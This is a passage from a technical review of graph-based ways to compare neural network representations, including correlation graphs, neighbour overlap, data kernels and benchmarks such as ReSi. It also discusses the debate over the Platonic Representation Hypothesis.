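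All 80 networks for a dataset learned the same task about equally well, yet the distance separated them by training method. The distance therefore reflects something about how a network was trained. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compared average accuracies but not individual predictions, so we can't tell whether the groups also differed in what they computed.

In a second experiment, they built ten graphs for each network, one from the images of each class. Sorting the 200 graphs from 20 networks into ten clusters gave a purity between 0.46 and 0.57. Random clusters of 20 graphs would score about 0.2, not the 0.1 they give, because purity credits each cluster with its most common class. The result is still well above chance, so the graph for one digit tends to resemble the graphs for the same digit in other networks.

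### The functional network of 2022

Zhang, Dong and colleagues had already clustered networks by their correlation graphs in *Functional Network* (2022), so the 2025 method mainly adds speed. They trained groups of 20 networks with dropout, with batch normalization or with neither, and counted the components and loops in each graph at every possible threshold. The distance between two networks was the squared difference between their counts, summed over all thresholds. Clustering by either count grouped the networks correctly, while clustering by test accuracy did not.

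At any threshold, the dropout networks had the fewest components and the batch-normalized networks had the most. Correlations were therefore generally stronger with dropout, so a plain average of the correlations might have separated the groups just as well.

Zhang and colleagues also simplified the graphs, keeping the maximum spanning tree and adding the strongest remaining edges up to a chosen density. At a density of 2.5%, all 120 networks in another experiment had "small-world" graphs, in which a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other but any two nodes are only a few steps apart. They measured this with

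$$\sigma=\frac{C/C_{\text{random}}}{L/L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $C$ is the average clustering among neighbours and $L$ the average path length. The values lay between 1.6 and 5.0, and anything above 1 counts as a small world. Zhang and colleagues saw a resemblance to the brain, but correlations produce some clustering by arithmetic alone. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9, and b and c have one of 0.8, then a and c must have at least 0.46. The random graphs in the comparison have no such constraint.

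### Co-activation graphs, communities and PageRank

In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) included the output units, so each class is also a node. They called the result a co-activation graph. They used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so doesn't assume a linear relationship, and dropped edges below 0.3. For MobileNetV2, an image classifier with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges.

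They looked for communities, groups of nodes with strong edges among themselves, using the Louvain algorithm. It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity,

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is an edge weight, $k_i$ is the total weight of node $i$'s edges, $m$ is the total weight in the graph, and $\delta$ is 1 if both nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight expected if the edges were placed at random. The algorithm put the four vehicle classes in one community; deer, dog and horse in another; and frog, bird and cat in a third. With a setting that favours larger communities, the two animal groups merged.

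To find important neurons, Horta and colleagues used PageRank, which gives a node a high score if it has strong edges to other high-scoring nodes:

$$PR(i)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j}\frac{A_{ij}\,PR(j)}{k_j},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $d$ is usually 0.85. In all three of their networks, removing neurons with high PageRank quickly reduced accuracy, while removing those with low PageRank did little damage at first. Ranking neurons by $k_i$ alone gave inconsistent results, and on Fashion-MNIST the low-ranked neurons mattered more. This is odd, since PageRank usually follows $k_i$ closely when edges have no direction. Horta and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold affects both analyses.

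*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) applied these tools to networks trained with rewards to choose actions. One network drove a simulated taxi that had to deliver passengers before running out of fuel. A model checker, a program that checks every state the network's actions can lead to, verified that the taxi always completed its jobs. It also supplied the states for the graphs.

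They compared the states relevant to finishing one job with those relevant to finishing two. The most important neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two, but the communities overlapped by about 97%. Cutting the outgoing connections of the highest-ranked input features reduced the probability of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, and of finishing one job from 1 to 0. They didn't report the effect of cutting the connections of low-ranked features.

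The graph for one job came from only 12 states. With so few, even unrelated units typically have correlations of about 0.3 in magnitude, so some of the difference in rankings may be noise. Gross and Spieker also compared one network on different inputs, so their overlap figures don't measure how similar two separately trained networks are.

### Predicting how well a language model reads a text

A language model computes new activations for every token, so a single text is enough to produce a graph. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For one layer at a time, they recorded each unit's activation at every token and computed the signed correlation between every pair of units across the text. This gave about 10,000 graphs per model, with 768 nodes per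 graph in the smallest models.

They then trained a graph neural network, the probe, to predict the model's perplexity on a text from the graph alone. On unseen texts, its $R^2$ was 0.85 for GPT-2 and about 0.89 for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Simple statistics such as the total edge weight showed no clear relationship with perplexity.

Removing weak edges made the prediction noticeably less accurate, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as robust. With only the strongest 10% of edges kept, the best probes for these three models reached an $R^2$ of 0.77 to 0.78. With 1%, the correlation between predicted and actual perplexity was still above 0.71, which corresponds to about half the variance. Sparse graphs made larger models practical to study, and for six models with 2.8 to 14 billion parameters, $R^2$ ranged from 0.71 to 0.92.

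The graph also predicted perplexity after only eight training steps, when Pythia-160M had an average perplexity of about 43,000, little better than guessing among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Zheng and colleagues suggest that useful structure forms before the model learns to predict text. It seems more likely that much of the signal comes from the text itself. A repetitive text, for instance, produces repetitive activations and may also be easier to predict. Comparison with a probe given only simple facts about the text, such as its length and how often words recur, would show how much the graph adds.

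### Matching graphs between language models

To compare two models, Zheng and colleagues gave both the same texts and trained a probe for each. The probes learned to turn graphs from the same text into similar lists of numbers, and graphs from different texts into dissimilar ones. The score, GAUC, is the average probability that a graph's match from the same text ranks above a randomly chosen graph from another text, so guessing gives 0.5.

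| Models | GAUC |
|---|---|
| A model with itself | 0.97–0.99 |
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.94 |
| Two generations of Qwen | 0.93–0.96 |
| Different families | 0.87–0.92 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that different language models develop very similar graphs, but their score only shows that both graphs contain information about the text. If both graphs reveal that a text is about law, the probes can match them even if the graphs share no structure. A later version of the paper gives some support to this reading, since a linear probe could predict a question's subject from the graph.

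That version also proposes using the graphs as a fingerprint to detect copied models. After 16,000 further training steps, Pythia-160M still matched an earlier version of itself with a GAUC above 0.96. Two independently trained seeds scored 0.94, so the score makes it hard to tell a copy from a similar model. LLaVA, which adds image input to a descendant of the language model LLaMA, scored only 0.68 against LLaMA on text, lower than any pair of unrelated families in the table. This test used short image captions and 1% of the edges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much the score depends on the setup.

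A simpler approach is to compare summary statistics, as *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* does for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The nodes are features that a separate network extracted from each layer, and the edges connect features that are active together. Both models had small-world structure, communities and highly connected hubs, and their statistics were similar. This does not show that the same features are connected in both models, just as two airlines can have the same star-shaped network in different cities.

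### How the chosen inputs change the graph

In the toy network, the edge between A and B is 0.5 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Without the input 0, the edge is 1. If all the inputs are positive, B is never active and has no correlation with anything. The network's weights are the same in all three cases, so a distance between two correlation graphs is meaningful only if both networks received the same inputs.

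Rebuilding a graph from new examples checks that it isn't an accident of the sample. *FlowGenesis* (2026) does this for networks that grow and remove neurons during training, grouping the neurons with one set of test images and recomputing their correlations on another. This reduces noise, but it can't reveal behaviour that appears only on a different kind of input, so a backdoored classifier could still have an ordinary graph on clean images.

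The result also depends on how one measures whether two neurons are active together. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) uses cosine similarity, partly because it suits activations that are never negative. Unlike correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract each unit's average, so two units with activations (10, 11, 10, 11) and (10, 10, 11, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.998 but a correlation of 0. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, instead count how often two neurons both exceed their average activation for a class.

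### Correlation without influence

Units A and B are correlated because they receive the same input, although neither affects the other. Conversely, a later unit that computes $|x|$ is completely determined by $x$ but can be uncorrelated with it. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, its activations are 1, 0 and 1, and their correlation with $x$ is zero.

The graph of hidden units also does not determine the function. In the linear networks of the second section, flipping the sign of the output weights changes the function but leaves the graph the same. Mixing the hidden units of these networks can change the graph without affecting the function.

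Rotating a language model's residual stream has a similar effect. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 3 and 1 have a correlation of 0.5 after a 45-degree rotation, although the model can still compute the same function. The nodes in Zheng and colleagues' graphs are the units of this stream, so the graphs depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

When Zheng and colleagues set the most strongly connected units in GPT-2 to zero, perplexity rose by a factor of up to 263, far more than when they zeroed weakly connected units. This is good evidence that strongly connected units matter to the model's output. But to show that an edge between two units reflects influence, one would have to change the first unit and measure the effect on the second.

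## Comparing which inputs each model treats as neighbours

A neighbour graph joins each input to the k inputs that the model represents most similarly. If two models receive the same inputs, their graphs have the same nodes, even if the models differ in width, depth or architecture. Comparing these graphs edge by edge therefore doesn't require matching the models' units first, as it does for correlation graphs, whose nodes are units.

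### Five inputs with two neighbours each

Suppose two models each represent five words as directions in a plane, so that a single angle describes each word. The smaller the angle between two words, the more similar their representations.

| Word | Angle in model 1 | Nearest two in model 1 | Angle in model 2 | Nearest two in model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0° | oak, bee | 15° | bee, oak | 2 |
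| Oak | 10° | rose, bee | 40° | wolf, rose | 1 |
| Bee | 30° | oak, rose | 0° | rose, oak | 2 |
| Dog | 70° | wolf, bee | 75° | wolf, oak | 1 |
| Wolf | 85° | dog, bee | 50° | oak, dog | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so their mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.7. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, define this score as an average over all $n$ inputs, which comes to

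$$S=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i |P_i\cap Q_i|,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the two models. Averaging the Jaccard overlap of the lists instead gives 0.6. Hryniowski and Wong (2020), in *Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks*, used that version to compare the layers of a single network.

An overlap of 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance, because each word has just four possible neighbours and picking two at random would give an overlap of 0.5 on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected overlap between unrelated representations is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

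The edges have a direction. In model 1, bee is one of dog's nearest neighbours, but dog is not one of bee's. Hryniowski and Wong kept the directions because both ways of dropping them cause problems. Keeping only mutual links can leave an input with no neighbours. Treating every link as mutual gives some inputs far more neighbours than others, and in model 1 it would join bee to all four other words.

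If we rotate model 1 by 30°, the angles become 30°, 40°, 60°, 100° and 115°. The differences between them stay the same, so the graph does too. This holds in any number of dimensions, because rotations and reflections preserve every dot product between inputs.

A neighbour graph can therefore compare two residual streams that differ by a rotation, where matching individual units finds almost no counterparts. But two networks that compute the same function can still have different neighbour graphs. In the toy network from the first section, rescaling one hidden unit can change an input's nearest neighbour without changing any output.

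The graph also leaves out how far away the neighbours are. If we move dog and wolf in model 1 to 150° and 165°, every word keeps the same two neighbours, so the overlap between the old and new versions is 1, but their CKA is 0.95. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that any change of distances that preserves their order leaves all the neighbour lists unchanged but can lower CKA.

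You and colleagues tested whether models that share neighbours also agree on the distances. They first divided each model's distances by its own 90th percentile, to put them on a common scale. A shared neighbour then counts not as 1 but as

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are its rescaled distances in the two models and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. Between vision and language models, the overlap fell as the tolerance became stricter, and the tendency of more capable models to agree more also faded. Some of this is unavoidable, since the middle setting, $\tau=0.01$, is already severe. At that setting a difference of 1% in distance reduces the weight to 0.37, and a difference of 10% reduces it to almost nothing.

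### How k and the number of inputs affect the overlap

Hryniowski and Wong varied k for LeNet-5, a small classifier trained on MNIST digits. The overlap between its layers generally rose as k went from 15 to 6,000, then fell at 12,000. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so with k = 6,000 an image's neighbours in the late layers are mostly images of the same digit. With k = 12,000, about half of the neighbours must come from other digits, and these vary more between layers.

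The number of inputs matters just as much, and it is central to a dispute over whether models become more alike as they improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that more capable networks converge on one representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was neighbour overlap with k = 10 on 1,024 captioned images, where the vision model received each image and the language model received its caption.

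Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with up to 15 million images to choose neighbours from. As the collection grew, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When k, the number of neighbours, was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine distinctions.

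Shi and colleagues reply that when k is fixed, the neighbours are closer in a larger collection, so the score measures agreement over shorter distances. The score therefore falls at least partly because it is measuring something different. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't contradict the conclusion about fine distinctions. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so overlap doesn't necessarily collapse as a collection grows.

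Gröger and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that unrelated representations get a higher CKA when they have more units per input. They corrected for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and recomputing the score many times. With $c$ as the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

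Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about overall geometry, because the CKA figures came from the best of many layer pairs. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model.

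### The data kernel and the random dot product graph

An overlap score is a single number for a pair of models. Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023), in *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels*, developed a test that shows which inputs the two models represent differently. Foundation models are large models that learn from unlabelled data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The data kernel of such a model is its neighbour graph written as a table. If the rows of $Y$ are the model's representations of $N$ inputs, the table is

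$$A=\mathrm{TOP}_k(YY^\top),$$

where $\mathrm{TOP}_k$ replaces the $k$ largest entries in each row with 1 and the rest with 0, ignoring each input's similarity to itself.

Two models will almost never have identical tables, so the test needs an estimate of how much difference to expect by chance. Duderstadt and colleagues took this estimate from the random dot product graph, a standard statistical model of networks that Athreya, Fishkind and colleagues (2017) survey in *Statistical inference on random dot product graphs*. In this model every node has a hidden position, and each edge is drawn independently, with a probability equal to the dot product of its two nodes' positions. For example, if two articles about plants have positions (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), the probability of an edge between them is 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. The probability of an edge between the first article and one about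 music at (0.1, 0.7) is 0.15.

We see only the edges, but we can estimate the positions from the table's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. If $U$ holds the eigenvectors and $S$ the eigenvalues, the estimate is $\hat Z=US^{1/2}$. Its orientation is arbitrary, because rotating all the positions together leaves every edge probability the same. An article could therefore have quite different coordinates in two graphs just because the estimates are rotated differently.

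A joint embedding solves this by estimating both sets of positions at once. Levin, Athreya and colleagues (2017), in *A Central Limit Theorem for an Omnibus Embedding*, combine the two tables into one that is twice as wide and twice as tall:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A^{(1)}&\tfrac12\big(A^{(1)}+A^{(2)}\big)\\[2pt]\tfrac12\big(A^{(1)}+A^{(2)}\big)&A^{(2)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $M$ give every article two points in the same space, one for each model. Because $M$ includes the averaged blocks, the two sets of points need no separate alignment. Levin and colleagues proved that if the two graphs have the same hidden positions, both of an article's points approach its true position, up to a common rotation, as the number of articles grows.

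### A p-value for every document

The distance between an article's two points indicates how differently the models represent it. To decide whether a distance is unusually large, Duderstadt and colleagues use a bootstrap, which simulates the distances that would arise if nothing had changed:

1. Estimate the hidden positions from the first model's graph.
2. Draw a random graph from those positions, embed it jointly with the first model's graph, and record the distance between each article's two points.
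3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Embed the two real graphs jointly and measure the same distances.

An article's p-value is the share of simulated distances that exceed its real distance. A low p-value means the two models differ more on that article than randomly redrawing the edges would explain.

*The Importance of Being Correlated* (2020) shows that the joint embedding makes the estimated positions correlated even when the two graphs are independent. The simulated graphs go through the same procedure, so the comparison with them should account for much of this added correlation.

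The larger difficulty is that a neighbour graph isn't a random dot product graph. Its edges aren't independent, because each input is assigned exactly k neighbours and can gain one only by losing another. They also aren't redrawn at random, since the same model always produces the same graph from the same articles. The simulated variation therefore doesn't correspond to anything that happens in training, and in particular it doesn't measure how much the graph would change if the model were trained with a new seed.

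### The BERT model that never saw plants

Duderstadt and colleagues tried the method on two versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The training data were encyclopedia articles in 14 classes, with 40,000 articles per class. They trained one model on everything except the plant articles, and the baseline on a random sample of all 14 classes with the same total size. Both models made three passes through their data and reached similar training losses. The graphs covered 10,000 held-out articles, with k = 64.

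The p-values tended to be lower for plant articles than for other classes, as one would hope, but they were also lower for animals and natural places. Duderstadt and colleagues infer that the baseline had used what it learned about plants to represent these related subjects. If so, the test detected an effect of the missing data that nobody had specified in advance.

However, the two models also started from different random weights. A new seed alone could change many neighbours, and the bootstrap doesn't account for that. Duderstadt and colleagues checked that the p-values were evenly spread when the null hypothesis was true, as they should be in a valid test, but their null hypothesis is that both graphs come from the same random dot product graph. Two BERT models trained on the same data with different seeds might not satisfy that hypothesis.

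The differences between classes are better evidence than the individual p-values, since there is no obvious reason for a new seed to affect plants most. But a new seed could still affect plants and animals more than other classes. The sample has about 700 articles per class, so most of an article's 64 neighbours probably belong to its own class. Encyclopedia entries on plant and animal species are often short and formulaic. If a model represents hundreds of them almost identically, tiny differences decide which 64 are nearest, and those differences could easily change from seed to seed. Training several baselines with different seeds and comparing them class by class would test this. If plants and animals stood out there too, the missing articles would not be the explanation.

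### A map of seven models

The same distances can summarize a whole model. Duderstadt and colleagues measured the distance between two models by subtracting one's matrix of positions from the other's and taking the spectral norm of the result, which is the most that matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. They did this for every pair among seven BERT models, then used multidimensional scaling to place the models as points so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible.

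The seven models trained on different mixtures of articles about educational institutions, artists and plants. Three trained on only one of these classes each, three on half the articles from each of two, and one on a third of the articles from each of the three. All seven also trained on the other 11 classes, and every model had the same amount of text. The mixtures can be drawn as a triangle with a model at each corner, one in the middle of each side and one in the centre. The map calculated from the neighbour graphs looked similar to this triangle after Duderstadt and colleagues rotated and scaled it to fit.

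They then used the model trained on all the articles about educational institutions, and none about artists or plants, as a reference point. Distance from this model correlated with two other measures, with an $R^2$ above 0.8 for each. The first was how often a simple classifier trained on a model's representations agreed with one trained on the reference model's. The second was pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts hidden words, on 1,000 articles about educational institutions.

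Seven models are too few to support a strong conclusion, and they are not spread evenly. Of the six besides the reference, three were trained on no articles about educational institutions and three on a third or a half of them. A straight line fits two clusters of points well almost regardless of how the points vary within each cluster. In addition, training on more of these articles should both improve a model's predictions of similar text and make its training data more like the reference model's. The correlation therefore doesn't show that distance would predict performance among models that differ in size, architecture or seed.

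Neither measure directly compares the models' outputs. The classifiers are new ones built on the models' representations, so their agreement shows that similar information is available in both models. Two models with equal pseudo-perplexity can still predict different words.

Duderstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were highly controlled and provide limited evidence about other settings. They also warn that the bootstrap takes a lot of computation, because every round requires a large matrix decomposition. For 10,000 articles, the joint table has 20,000 rows and columns. Later work, including *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), adapts the approach to models that one can observe only through their answers.

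### Graph-Based Similarity

A data kernel treats all k neighbours alike. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, keep the strength of each link. In their score, Graph-Based Similarity, the weight of an edge is the cosine similarity between the representations of two inputs, and each input keeps only its k strongest edges. If $a_i$ is the row of edge weights for input $i$ in one network and $b_i$ is the row for the same input in the other, the score is

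$$s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i\cdot b_i}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_i\rVert}.$$

For the five words above, using k = 2 and excluding each word's similarity to itself, this score is 0.73, close to the unweighted overlap of 0.7. The two are generally close when an input's strongest edges have similar weights, because the score then depends mainly on which neighbours the lists share.

Chen and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change when a representation is rotated or all its activations are multiplied by the same positive number. The edge weights depend only on the angles between inputs, which both operations preserve. CKA has the same two invariances. Graph-Based Similarity also ignores the length of each input's vector, so it would miss the difference between two networks that differ only in how strongly they respond to each input. Like CKA, it changes under other invertible linear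 maps.

They used the test that had made CKA popular, which matches each layer to its counterpart in a copy of the network trained from a different seed. They trained ten copies each of a 10-layer convolutional network, VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and built the graphs from 500 images. Graph-Based Similarity found the right layer more often than CKA overall. Its accuracy depended little on k, the number of neighbours kept. Keeping one instead of ten lowered it by less than 6%, and keeping all the edges lowered it slightly. Even with five images in total, the method correctly matched 61% of the layers in VGG16 and 84% in ResNet18. Dropping weak edges also improved two variants of CKA, so some of the advantage may come from sparsity rather than from the way the score compares graphs.

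Matching layers is a fairly narrow test, and a benchmark of networks with known differences would be more demanding. A journal version, *Graph-Based Similarity of Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), reports using the method to predict how well a pretrained model transfers to new tasks and to decide which parts of a network to remove.

They also compared all the layers within single networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. VGG and ResNet networks consist of blocks of several layers, and layers in the same block generally resembled each other most. Judging by eye from heat maps, the blocks stood out more clearly than with CKA, especially on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the VGG networks trained on ImageNet, similarity was very low even within a block.

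Another experiment used adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Chen and colleagues created these images to fool one VGG16 network and gave them to VGG networks trained from other starting weights. The networks' graphs were fairly similar at every depth for ordinary images, but less similar for adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that an attack can fool several networks without activating the same features in each. But the attacks succeeded on only 41% to 56% of images even against the network they were designed for, so the networks may simply have given different answers for many images.

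Chen and colleagues use the same graph to measure what they call functional similarity. They count the triangles, sets of three inputs that are all joined to one another, and calculate the share whose inputs all belong to the same class. This share rises with depth. It was also high when a small trained layer connected the early part of one trained ResNet18 to the later part of another, and low when the early part was untrained.

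The share of same-class triangles shows how well a layer separates the classes, which helps in judging whether a classifier could use that layer. But it is computed from one graph at a time, so it doesn't compare two networks' answers.

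## Testing neighbour-graph scores on known differences and on medical models

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of networks with known differences. It runs six tests on 24 measures of representational similarity, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Three of the measures compare neighbour graphs. One is the average Jaccard overlap of the two models' neighbour lists. Rank similarity also takes into account the order of the shared neighbours. Second-order cosine similarity compares how close an input is, in each model, to every neighbour on either list.

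### Two kinds of ground truth

Testing a measure requires knowing in advance which networks are alike. Two of the tests are based on the networks' predictions. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their seed. For each pair, they recorded the difference in accuracy and, separately, the difference in individual outputs, calculated as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities. A good measure should rate a pair as less similar when its predictions differ more, so a measure's score is the rank correlation between its similarity ratings and the differences in predictions.

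In the other four tests, the differences come from the design of the experiment:

- **Random labels.** Five models learn the correct labels and five learn random ones. Some versions add groups with 25%, 50% or 75% random labels.
- **Shortcuts.** The training inputs contain an artificial feature that gives away the label, and its reliability varies between groups.
- **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs.
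- **Order of layers.** Within one network, neighbouring layers should be more alike than distant ones.

In the first three of these, two models from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups. The area under the precision–recall curve shows how consistently same-group pairs come first when all pairs are sorted by similarity. A perfect similarity measure scores 1, and guessing scores roughly the share of pairs that belong to the same group, which is 0.44 with two groups of five models and 0.17 with five such groups.

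Both kinds of ground truth can be doubted. If two models predict differently, the cause may be the final classification layer and not the representation being measured. Two models with the same training may still reach their answers in different ways. Klabunde and colleagues checked that each group behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish how the models work internally.

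### No measure wins every test

The table shows results for one model from each domain. Each cell lists the figures for GraphSAGE (classifying graph nodes), BERT (film reviews) and ResNet18 (photographs), in that order.

| Test | Jaccard overlap of neighbours | CKA | Best of the 24 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.28 / 0.17 / −0.11 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.35 / 0.36 |
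| Output difference | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.56 / 0.45 |
| Random labels | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.88 / 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.62 / 0.98 |
| Order of layers | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.97 |

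The scores in the last column come from different measures. Over all the models and datasets, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard overlap, which few people had used for this purpose, ranked first for vision, and all three neighbour measures did well on graphs. The neighbour measures were also the best at detecting shortcuts in BERT, with a score of 0.64, but they were poor at distinguishing BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones.

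A small change to a measure can matter as much as switching to a different measure. The benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation. The only difference between the versions is that one first scales both representations to the same overall size. For GraphSAGE, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. For BERT models with random labels, the version without scaling did better, at 0.86 against 0.49.

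The row for output differences bears most directly on whether two networks have learned the same function, and even its best figures are moderate. This may be partly because models that differ only in their seed tend to give similar outputs, which leaves little difference to detect. Ten models also form only 45 pairs, and each model belongs to nine of them, so one unusual model can shift a correlation considerably. Even so, none of these scores could be used to tell how far two models' predictions differ.

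### Separating families of vision models

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, asked a related question about 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. The self-supervised models learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. A measure does well if similarities within a family are clearly higher than similarities between families:

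$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarities.

| Measure | How it compares two representations | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (representational similarity analysis) | Correlates their tables of distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| CKA | Compares their tables of similarities between inputs | 3.91 |
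| Soft matching | Matches units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotates one onto the other | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Fits any linear map from one to the other | 2.09 |
| Two forms of canonical correlation | Look for shared directions after any linear map | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Measures that allow more flexible transformations of one representation into the other separate the families less, because an unrestricted linear map can remove many of the differences between them. Wu and colleagues did not include neighbour overlap, so their ranking gives only indirect evidence about it.

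They then combined the measures using similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. Each measure gives a graph whose nodes are the 35 models and whose edges are their similarities. The method repeatedly updates each graph from the average of the others, passing information only along each model's five strongest links. These updates preserve links that several measures support and reduce weak links found by only one. The fused graph reached a $d'$ of 12.42.

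That figure probably overstates how much the measures add to one another. Spreading similarity along strong links makes clusters tighter by design, and tight clusters raise $d'$. Wu and colleagues compared the fused graph with a plain average of the measures, which doesn't include this spreading. It would have been fairer to compare the fused graph with a single measure after the same spreading.

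In the fused graph, the self-supervised models formed one cluster that included both convolutional networks and transformers. Self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to ResNets trained with labels, so the training objective can affect a representation more than the architecture does. A high $d'$ therefore shows that a measure detects how a model was built and trained, but not necessarily what function it computes.

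### How much agreement chance produces

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, rests partly on neighbour overlap. To judge such evidence, one needs to know what score two unrelated models would get. For CKA, the answer depends on the width of the layers. If two unrelated layers each have $d$ independent units with equal variance and we compare them on $n$ inputs, the CKA formula gives about

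$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units per layer, chance alone produces a CKA of about 0.5. With 4,096 units per layer, it produces about 0.8. Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers these figures, but wider layers can still look more alike because they are wider. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

Depth can also inflate scores. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. With two 24-layer models, that makes 576 chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models and found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately didn't remove the effect, because the search for the highest score came afterwards. They instead apply each shuffle from the previous section to all of a model's layers at once,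 search for the highest score again, and check whether the real highest score exceeds the shuffled ones.

The Procrustes distance fared no better than CKA under this correction, with its correlation with the ability of language models falling from 0.89 to 0.39. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. They found no agreement above chance, which suggests that models with shared neighbours still differ on how close those neighbours are. In their view, the overall result "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis, because models that converged on the whole geometry would also converge on neighbours.

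Koepke and colleagues interpret the same result differently. They argue that ten neighbours among 1,024 images reveal only broad categories, so the "local" agreement that survives the correction and the "global" agreement that vanishes both reflect the same coarse overlap. They also found that overlap rises with better language models but levels off for recent ones, and that it falls when an image has several valid captions instead of one.

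Beating chance is also a low standard in a large collection. The overlap of 0.008 among 15 million images is roughly 12,000 times the chance level, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ. Koepke and colleagues argue that converged models should agree at every level of detail, so a large multiple of chance is evidence of some shared structure but not of convergence. This seems right, though it leaves open whether the shared part grows as models improve, as the hypothesis predicts.

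### A defence based on spanning trees

The most direct defence comes from You and colleagues, who dispute the idea that only local structure converges. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA also depends on how similar they are numerically. Comparing the two scores therefore confuses whether the agreement is local or global with whether it covers distances. To separate these questions, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances.

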